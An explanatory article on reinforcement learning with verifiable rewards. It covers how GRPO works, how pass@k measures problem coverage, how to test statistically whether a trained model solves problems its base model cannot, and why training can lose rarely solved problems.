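# Can changes to exploration make self-trained language models solve problems their base models cannot?

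## Background: training on checked answers and counting solvable problems

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own answers. The model attempts problems whose solutions a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with unit tests, and training then makes the kinds of answer that passed more probable. Because no person has to write or grade solutions, developers can run the method on large numbers of problems. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two early "reasoning models", gained much of their skill in mathematics and programming from RLVR.

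A model trained with RLVR usually gets more problems right on its first attempt than its base model, the model it was trained from. When both get many attempts at each problem, the base model tends to catch up, and with a few hundred attempts it may solve as many problems as the trained model, or more. Some researchers take this to mean that RLVR only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Others think that the usual training recipes explore too little, and that better ones would let a model solve problems its base model cannot.

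### How a model trains on its own checked answers

A language model writes text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and draws each one at random from a probability distribution, so it can produce many different answers to the same problem. RLVR depends on this variety. At each training step, the model generates a group of complete answers, or rollouts, for each problem in a batch. The checker gives every rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. An update to the model's weights then raises the probability of the rollouts that scored above their group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. The next step samples from the updated model.

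Expert iteration is a simpler related method that trains a model only on correct answers. Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) used it in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*. They sampled 96 answers to each training question, removed wrong answers and duplicates, fine-tuned a model on the rest, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

The most common RLVR algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO drops that network and uses the average score of the group as the yardstick. For a group with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

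$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose that 2 of 8 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. If all 8 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing. Under this formula a problem that the model never solves during training teaches it nothing directly.

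Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. GRPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio between a token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that produced the rollout, and it clips that ratio to a band from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. Once an update has moved a token's probability to the edge of the band in the favoured direction, there is no further gain from pushing it along. Clipping limits the change within one step. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits how far the model drifts over the whole run. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions, here tokens). The full objective is

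$$J(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the divergence is the average, over answers that the model in training produces, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In practice *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

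which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If training has doubled the probability of a token, the estimate for that token is about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drifting, and practice varies enormously. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 0.0001, and several later recipes leave the penalty out.

### Counting solvable problems with pass@k

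Accuracy on a single attempt does not distinguish a problem that a model solves one time in fifty from one that it never solves. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, can distinguish them, and it is the usual measure of what a model is able to solve. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which presented OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, brought the measure into wide use. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. A user without a checker could not get all of that gain, since someone would still have to pick out the correct sample.

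If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Nobody knows $p$, and drawing exactly $k$ answers and looking for a success gives a noisy result. The Codex paper's solution was to draw a larger number $n$ of answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

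averaged over all problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ answers, out of the $n$ drawn, that contain no correct one. With 8 answers, 1 of them correct, and $k = 4$, there are 70 ways to select four answers and 35 of them miss the correct one, so the estimate is 0.5. It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 1/8 straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead. That gives about 0.41, and the shortcut is biased: on average it comes out too low, because the curve bends downward as $p$ grows. The binomial formula has no such bias.

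Coverage is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a given number of samples. When the base and trained models get the same number of samples, expansion is the set of problems that only the trained model solves, and shrinkage is the set that only the base model solves. Pass@k measures the net result, so the two models can have equal scores even if each solves problems that the other does not.

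Two problems are enough to show how a model can improve and lose coverage at once. Let the base model solve the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.05. After training, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0. Average pass@k over the two problems is then:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
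| 64 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

On one attempt, the trained model scores more than twice as high as the base model. Its score then levels off at 0.50 because more attempts don't help it solve the second problem. The base model has a small chance of solving that problem on each attempt, so it is nearly certain to solve it at least once in 64 attempts. The two curves cross between four and five attempts. This pattern, in which the trained model leads at small $k$ and falls behind at larger $k$, is called a crossover.

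The zero in the example is a simplification. If training had instead cut the second probability to 0.001, the trained model would still fail that problem in 94% of runs of 64 attempts, but it would almost always succeed with about 4,000 attempts. "Unsolvable" therefore always means unsolved within some number of attempts. On real benchmarks, a small gap between two curves may also be sampling noise, and only a statistical test can rule that out.

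### The finding that set the challenge

*DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of the problem. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers on two mathematics benchmarks but did not raise pass@k. The paper's explanation was that training had ranked correct answers higher among those the model was already likely to give, without improving its underlying ability. A month later, Havrilla and colleagues found that expert iteration raised the pass@96 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on grade-school word problems from 0.72 to 0.80. The lower figure, however, was for the model after supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, not for the pretrained model. Even with this gain, they concluded that their models had explored little beyond the solutions that fine-tuning had already made available.

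In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues systematically compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on three kinds of task in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, ranging from grade-school exercises to competition problems. For programming, they tested two publicly released coding models, and for visual reasoning, a Qwen model that reads images. They gave the base and trained models the same prompts, without worked examples, and used the same sampling settings.

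In all three domains, the trained models scored higher at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. Two models known for strong results on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that set, but the base models eventually overtook them too.

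Yue and colleagues also followed a GRPO run of their own, starting from Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 competition-level problems, with 821 similar problems held out for testing. All figures are percentages:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
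| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The evidence for shrinking coverage in this run comes mainly from its later part. At step 150, pass@256 was less than one point below the base model's, except on MATH500, an easier benchmark, where it was a point above. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell by two points. On the held-out problems, pass@1 rose by only about three points over the same period, and pass@256 fell by more than four.

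Unlike averages, lists of the individual problems solved show which ones a model gained or lost through training. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a slice of a programming benchmark for which the paper lists every solved problem, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20. The trained model solved one problem that the base model had not, but failed on four that the base model had solved.

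With hundreds of attempts, a base model might reach the right number by luck, even if its reasoning is nonsense. But the same pattern appeared in programming, where a lucky guess could not plausibly pass a full set of unit tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, with one unclear case set aside, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they give no sign that the base model's lead came from guessing.

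A further test measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model. They were among the answers the base model was likely to give, so the paper concluded that RLVR had introduced no new reasoning paths. This part of the argument is weaker because the test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Distillation, in which a smaller model trains on reasoning written out by a stronger one, gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, scored clearly higher than its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k on the pass@k curve, while an RLVR-trained version of the same starting model did not. This shows that training can widen a 7B model's coverage and that pass@k can detect the improvement. It also suggests that ordinary RLVR falls short because it can only reinforce solutions the model happens to sample,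 whereas distillation provides solutions from another model.

None of the variations that Yue and colleagues tried closed the gap. Six algorithms ended with pass@256 between 65.5 and 67.7 on the training problems, against 67.2 for the base model. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large $k$, and adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods. They called for continual scaling of training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment, and left open whether scaled-up RLVR could eventually overtake the base model. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, made the paper a runner-up for its best-paper award, and the selection committee hoped the result would prompt new training methods. In their talk there, Yue and colleagues reported that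 a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a much stronger reasoning model trained purely with RLVR, had the same outcome.

### Four proposed remedies and what counts as a base model

Four changes to training have since become the main candidates for getting past this limit.

- **Prolonged training with reference resets** runs for far longer than usual and periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the model, so that the KL penalty no longer ties the model to its starting point; *Scaling Up RL* applied it to a small model for about 16,000 GPU hours.
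- **Entropy regularization** adds a bonus to the objective for keeping the model's choices spread out (entropy measures that spread), which, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) explains, is meant to stop the model from settling too early on a few ways of answering.
- **Heavier weight on wrong answers** shifts the emphasis from rewarding successes to penalizing failures, and Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, went as far as training on wrong answers alone.
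- **Training only on hard problems** restricts updates to problems that the current model seldom or never solves, in the strictest version, by Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, to those without a single correct rollout.

Gains are reported relative to a base model, but the term covers very different starting points. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used models that had only been pretrained on raw text. For programming, they followed the common practice of starting from models with further training, because RLVR on purely pretrained models tends to be unstable there. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) uses the term for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions. *Scaling Up RL* uses it for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a much stronger model.

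Researchers often have good reasons for these choices. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) treats the choice of base model as part of the experimental design, because a model that is too weak fails for lack of basic skills, and one that is too strong reaches maximum accuracy before training can show anything. The paper rejected one candidate as too weak and another because it reached 97.8% accuracy after 20 training steps, and settled on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

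The choice of starting model still affects what a gain means. If a distilled model has wider coverage after training, it has improved, but the result doesn't show how much of the new coverage comes from material that the stronger teacher supplied. Zhu and colleagues used two base models, one of which, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or in a "thinking" mode with long reasoning. They trained and tested it with that mode off, so an improvement over this baseline may be an ability that the original model already shows with the mode on.

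## How to test whether a trained model solves problems its base model cannot

A trained model can appear to solve problems its base model cannot because the evaluator tested the two under different conditions or read too much into a small difference. In a sound test, the evaluator first fixes the exact base model, prompts, decoding settings, token limit and number of samples per problem. The evaluator then compares the two models' results problem by problem, counts gains and losses separately, calculates an uncertainty interval for the difference, and checks that the correct answers were not guesses.

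### Giving both models the same conditions

If a run started from a distilled model and the evaluator compares the result with the purely pretrained one, the measured gain includes what the model learned from its teacher.

Decoding settings determine which answers a model can produce. A common choice is a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, and a top-p of 0.95, which at each step keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token will never appear, however many samples the evaluator draws.

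A trained model can appear to solve problems its base model cannot when it has only learned the expected answer format. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested models on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. The checker often rejected the base model's answers because of their format, such as a row of digits without the expected spaces, while the trained model knew the format from practising on the same collection. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and loosened the rules for extracting answers before counting results.

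The token limit matters even more. A checker normally marks an answer wrong if the model runs out of tokens before stating a result, and base models often write longer or less disciplined reasoning than trained ones. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured the effect on DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR-trained version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using the same 1,000 mathematics problems at three limits. Differences are in percentage points, trained model minus base model:

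| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at largest k | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible, but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Statistically supported |

The trained model's first-attempt lead at a limit of 8,000 tokens shrank by more than half when the base model had enough tokens to finish its answers. The 8,000-token limit also hid the crossover, because it cut off base model attempts that would have reached correct answers.

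A short token limit can also bias the comparison against trained models. On two sets of programming problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and a second trained model beat their base model on the first attempt, and the results did not support a crossover in which the base model overtook them with more attempts. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers and 50% of the base model's, and both trained models did worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64.

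Raising the token limit does not always let a model finish its answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B left 78% of its answers unfinished at 8,000 tokens and 77% at 32,000. One RLVR-trained version led it by 38 points at k = 128, but at least part of that lead must come from learning to stop and state an answer rather than from a gain in coverage.

### Counting gains and losses problem by problem

Once both models have answered the same problems under the same conditions, each problem falls into one of four groups. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 problems:

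| | Trained model solves it | Trained model does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model solves it** | 70 preserved | 8 lost |
| **Base model does not** | 3 gained | 19 solved by neither |

Wu and colleagues summarize such a table with two rates. The retention rate is the share of the base model's solved problems that the trained model also solves, here 70 out of 78, or 90%. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved problems that the base model did not solve, here 3 out of 73, or 4%. Coverage fell from 78 problems to 73.

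The net change in the number of problems solved can be zero even when a trained model and its base model solve different problems. On a set of 50 language problems, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12, but only 10 of these were the same. A trained model can also have a high discovery rate and still lose more problems than it gains. Of the eight trained models that Wu and colleagues compared with their base models, the small model OLMo-2-0425-1B had the highest discovery rate, about 10%, but it gained 83 problems and lost 104.

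Discovery rates depend on how many benchmark problems the base model leaves unsolved. AceReason's base model solved 2,771 of 3,404 problems, so training could add at most 633. The trained model solved 28 of those but failed on 56 that the base model had solved. A low discovery rate on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that training cannot extend coverage.

The counts are also noisy for problems that a model rarely solves. If two models each solve a problem once in 256 attempts on average, and each gets 256 attempts, each has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once. The problem then has a 23% chance of counting as gained and an equal chance of counting as lost, even though both models are equally likely to solve it. A simple control is to draw a second batch of attempts from the base model and count the problems it solves that the first batch did not. In all eight comparisons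 by Wu and colleagues, losses outnumbered gains, but chance could easily produce some of the smaller margins, such as 23 to 16 and 4 to 3.

### Putting an interval on the difference

Papers usually plot pass@k curves for the base and trained models, sometimes with an error bar at each k, and look for the point where the curves cross. These error bars cannot establish a crossover, because the estimates at every k come from the same batch of answers. If a model gives 2 correct answers out of 128 to a problem, the binomial formula puts its pass@64 at 0.752 and its pass@65 at 0.760. If it had by chance given only one correct answer, both estimates would have dropped, to 0.500 and 0.508. The estimate at one k therefore almost determines the estimate at the next. If a benchmark happens to include a few problems on which the trained model does badly, they lower its curve at every large k, so trailing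 the base model at a hundred consecutive values of k is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

A claim that the curves cross must also hold at two values of k. An evaluator who scans many values of k for a gap has many chances of a false alarm. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, is too strict here because it doesn't account for the overlap between the tests. In a simulation by Yang, it detected a real loss 11% of the time, while a method that accounts for the overlap detected it 22% of the time.

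That method works on the paired difference curve, $D(k)$, which is the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems.

1. For each problem $i$ and each $k$, compute the difference $\psi_i(k)$ between the two models' pass@k estimates. The average over all $m$ problems is $\hat D(k)$, and the standard deviation across problems is $\hat s(k)$.
2. Draw one random number $g_i$ per problem from a standard normal distribution and compute
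$$Z^*(k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i\,\bigl(\psi_i(k) - \hat D(k)\bigr)$$
This imitates how the curve might have moved with a different draw of problems. Because each problem keeps the same $g_i$ at every $k$, the imitation has the same correlations as the real curve.
3. Find the largest value of $|Z^*(k)|/\hat s(k)$ over all $k$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and let $c$ be the value that 95% of the results stay below.
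4. Draw the band $\hat D(k) \pm c\,\hat s(k)/\sqrt m$.

In about 95% of such experiments, the band contains the entire true curve. The data support a crossover if the band lies entirely above zero at some $k$ and entirely below zero at some larger $k$.

Yang applied the method to DeepScaleR on 1,060 competition problems, from which he had removed any overlap with its training data, at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Here $c$ was about 2.55, against 1.96 for an ordinary 95% error bar. The results, again in percentage points, include:

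| k | Difference | 95% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.60 | +6.55 to +8.64 |
| 10 | +1.04 | +0.10 to +1.98 |
| 32 | −0.45 | −1.53 to +0.64 |
| 61 | −1.23 | −2.46 to −0.01 |
| 128 | −1.98 | −3.59 to −0.37 |

The measured curve drops below zero at k = 22, but given the width of the band, the true crossing could be anywhere between 11 and 61. The base model still ran out of tokens more often here, on 7.8% of its answers against 0.7% for the trained model. That imbalance does not explain the crossover, which remained supported even when up to 83% of the base model's failed, cut-off answers were assumed to be correct had they finished.

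The same band can support a claim of wider coverage if its lower edge is above zero at the largest k tested. Yang fine-tuned a small model on reference solutions, and at k = 4,096 it solved 24 more of 3,000 problems than its base model, a lead of 0.80 percentage points with a band from 0.23 to 1.37. AceReason-Nemotron-7B did not meet that standard on the competition problems. It was ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, but the band stayed above zero only up to k = 33.

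### What the audit of public models found

Yang used the method to re-examine nine public RLVR models at token limits common in earlier work, from 3,000 to 16,000. The models were tested on 500 problems from MATH-500 and 500 from DeepScaleR's training data. The measured curves crossed in six of the nine comparisons, but only one met the criterion for a supported crossover. That comparison involved a version of Qwen2.5-7B from SimpleRL-Zoo, a family of models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence that coverage shrinks. It met the criterion narrowly, as the upper edge of the band fell below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 percentage points.

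An evaluator who tests many models at the 5% level should expect an occasional false positive. The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring a smaller p-value for the most significant result. Among the four SimpleRL-Zoo models, the smallest p-value was 0.017, for Qwen2.5-7B, which missed the corrected threshold of 0.0125. DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens also missed its threshold on a simpler test for a loss at any k, with a p-value of 0.029 against 0.01, and its crossover did not recur on 500 fresh problems.

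The audit weakens the evidence for these crossovers but doesn't show that the trained models kept their coverage. Three SimpleRL-Zoo models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trailed their base models by 1.7 to 2.5 points at k = 128. These results aren't independent, because all three models were tested on the same problems, but they point in the same direction. The tests also had limited power (the chance of detecting a real loss), which Yang put at 63% for DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens.

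With the longer limit and the new competition problems, the crossovers for DeepScaleR and ProRL-1.5B, which had undergone prolonged training, remained after correction. Two 7B models, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1, showed no supported loss up to k = 128 under the same conditions. Whether a crossover appears therefore depends on the model as well as the test conditions.

### Why more problems help more than more samples

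Two kinds of chance affect the measured difference. Sampled answers vary from one batch to the next, and a benchmark is itself only a sample of the problems that it could have contained. In Yang's decomposition,

$$\mathrm{Var}\{\hat D(k)\} = \frac{1}{m}\Bigl\{\text{variance between problems} + \text{average sampling noise within a problem}\Bigr\}$$

Drawing more answers per problem reduces only the second term in the braces. Adding problems divides both terms by a larger $m$.

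When $k$ equals the number of answers drawn, the difference between the curves is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by $m$. On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR lost 33 and gained 12, for a net loss of 21. Only those 45 problems affect the difference, and chance alone would typically shift the net figure by about the square root of 45, or nearly 7. With four times as many problems and the same rates, the net loss would be 84 and the typical shift only about 13.

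Yang calculated that, with a fixed total of about a million answers, a test of DeepScaleR at 16,000 tokens would be more likely to detect the loss if it used more problems and fewer answers per problem. Under the strict threshold of 0.01, the chance of detection was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 answers per model on each problem, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 answers per model on each. Very small effects require far more data. One of Yang's own GRPO-trained models would have needed 32,000 problems and over 16 million answers.

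Benchmarks of 30 competition problems are far too small to settle a question about coverage. In the AIME 2024 comparison by Yue and colleagues, the trained 7B model lost four problems that its base model solved and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight.

### Lucky guesses and the reasoning behind an answer

A model given enough attempts at a problem can get the right answer by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,024 attempts. More attempts also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts one in every 2,000 wrong answers, a model that never solves a problem still has a 98% chance of appearing to solve it within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues list such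 false acceptances as a limitation of their own counts. Blind guessing almost never works on problems with free-form answers, such as formulas, but a model can still reach the right result through faulty reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this flaw in pass@k accounts for much of the base models' apparent advantage. The paper's alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if its chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) and its final answer are both correct. It is otherwise calculated in the same way as pass@k.

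The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version, at up to 1,024 samples per problem. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B judged each one several times. The researchers applied three rules, accepting a solution if at least one, most or all of its judgments were favourable, and checked some of the hardest cases themselves. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in earlier studies. On CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers.

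Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for final answers alone could improve reasoning. Let $p_c$ be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large GRPO group, the average advantage of a sound rollout is $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$ and that of an unsound one is $-p_c(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p_c = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning. The argument requires $\alpha$ to exceed $\beta$, which can fail when a model habitually reaches right answers through unsound reasoning. It also requires some rollouts in the group to succeed, so it does not explain how a model could learn to solve a problem on which every rollout fails.

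The experiment has weaknesses, several of which the paper acknowledges. It covers one pair of models and only mathematics, and the judge makes mistakes. Those mistakes matter more as K grows, as lucky guesses do, because one wrongly approved solution makes a problem count as solved. The judge also had to decide whether reasoning was complete, so a base model that skips steps could lose credit for essentially correct solutions. The clear advantage appeared on two sets of 30 problems, and the shaded ranges around the curves show how much scores differed under the three scoring rules, not how much the result would vary with other problems. The results under the stricter measure are also somewhat at odds with the hand-checking by Yue and colleagues, who found sound reasoning behind most of the base models' rare successes, though in a small sample.

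Yang's supported crossovers are also inconclusive. Blind guessing cannot explain them, because none of the 1,060 problems was multiple-choice, but Yang checked only the final answers, not the reasoning. A stronger test would combine the two methods by checking the reasoning on a thousand or more problems and putting a simultaneous band around the difference in the resulting scores.

### What zero successes show

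When a model fails all $n$ attempts at a problem, Wu and colleagues give the exact 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. After 256 failures the success rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and after 8,192 failures as high as 0.037%, or about one success in 2,700 attempts. Without top-p or a similar cut-off, a language model gives every possible answer a nonzero probability, so no number of failures proves that the model cannot produce a solution.

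Results at 256 attempts are also a poor guide to results at 4,096. Success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both most likely produce 256 failures, but the chance of at least one success in 4,096 attempts is 98% for the first and 4% for the second. Yang tried to predict results at 4,096 attempts with a statistical model fitted to 256 answers per problem. For two of five trained models, its central predictions were wrong about whether the trained model would lead its base model. It predicted that one would lead when it actually trailed, and that the one fine-tuned on reference solutions would trail when it actually led.

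### A checklist for reading a claimed gain

- Identify the base model, and check that it had the same prompts, decoding settings and allowances for answer format as the trained model.
- Compare the shares of answers cut off at the token limit. If they differ widely, look for a repeat of the test at a higher limit.
- Look for separate counts of problems gained and lost, ideally with a second batch from the base model as a control.
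- Check that a simultaneous band around the paired difference stays above zero at the largest k, after correction if the paper tests several models.
- Convert percentages into problems. On a 30-problem benchmark, a gain of 3.3 points is one problem.
- If guessing or faulty reasoning could produce right answers, find out who or what checked the reasoning, and how reliably.
- Read "the base model cannot solve it" as "its success rate is probably below $3/n$", and distrust any claim about a k larger than the number of answers drawn.

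## Why ordinary training loses solvable problems

Two faults in ordinary GRPO training combine to reduce coverage. If the model rarely solves a problem, training seldom samples a correct rollout to reinforce. Every update also changes weights that all problems share, so progress on easier problems can make a rare solution even rarer.

### Rare successes and missing signal

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, a group of $G$ rollouts contains no correct answer with probability $(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, this gives:

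| Success rate per attempt | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all 8 rollouts are wrong | 98.4% | 92.3% | 66.3% | 43.0% |

GRPO gets no gradient from a group of rollouts that are all wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and each group has eight rollouts, training has to visit the problem about 13 times, on average, to get a group with a correct answer. Even with 64 rollouts per group, the chance that all of them are wrong is 53%.

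Groups in which every rollout is correct give no gradient either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) used 64 recorded answers to each problem in Big-Math, a large collection of mathematics problems, to estimate how often groups would be all correct or all wrong. For this reason, 44% of the problems would give no gradient with groups of 8, and 17% would give none with groups of 64.

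A model may have a workable method for a problem even when every answer in a group is wrong. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) attributes some of these all-wrong groups to a failure of selection, in which the model has a suitable strategy but almost always samples a different one.

A missing training signal cannot reduce coverage by itself, because the success rate on a problem with no gradient does not change. Liu (2026) shows in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that if each problem had its own policy and training followed the exact gradient, the success rate would never fall on any problem. A loss of coverage therefore requires something that the problems share.

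### How progress on one problem harms another

What they share is the model's weights. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, derived how a small update on answer $y$ to problem $x$ changes the probability of answer $y'$ to a different problem $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta \, A(x,y) \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

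Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage. The dot product is positive when the same change in the weights would make both answers more likely, and negative when a change that makes one more likely would make the other less likely. If $y$ is correct and the dot product is negative, reinforcing $y$ makes $y'$ less likely, even if $y'$ is a correct answer to its own problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls such conflicts between problems "prompt interference".

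Nguyen and colleagues tracked the effect in GRPO runs on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As training went on, updates increasingly affected answers outside their own batch, and the base model's correct solutions became less probable. After about 300 steps, average pass@256 across four benchmarks fell below the base model's. Pairs of checkpoints with a larger drop in the probability of earlier correct solutions also tended to have a larger drop in pass@128. This is a correlation, and the measure is imperfect because a particular solution can become less probable when the model starts solving the problem in another way.

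Qwen2.5-Math models can reason in ordinary language or by writing code. Language reasoning was more accurate on the training problems, but code reasoning was more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. During training, the model gradually stopped using code, and it did worse on the Minerva problems it had previously solved with code.

Clipping, which applies only to answers in the training batch, did little to prevent this. The share of probability ratios outside the permitted band stayed stable for those answers but kept growing for answers outside the batch.

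Interference also depends on how closely problems are related. In a small experiment in *POPE* (2026), a model trained on a hard problem alongside an unrelated easy one improved on the easy problem and stagnated on the hard one. When the easy problem was closely related instead, it slightly sped up learning on the hard one.

### Protecting the problems at risk

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, predicted which problems training would lose by sorting them according to the base model's success rate:

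| Category | Base model's success rate per attempt |
|---|---|
| Solved-easy | Above 60% |
| Reachable | 10% to 60% |
| Boundary | Below 10%, but with more than a 40% chance of a success in 256 attempts |
| Out-of-reach | At most a 40% chance of a success in 256 attempts |

A success rate of about 0.2% separates the last two categories. Training can cause the greatest losses on boundary problems, because the base model usually fails them but can solve many with repeated sampling.

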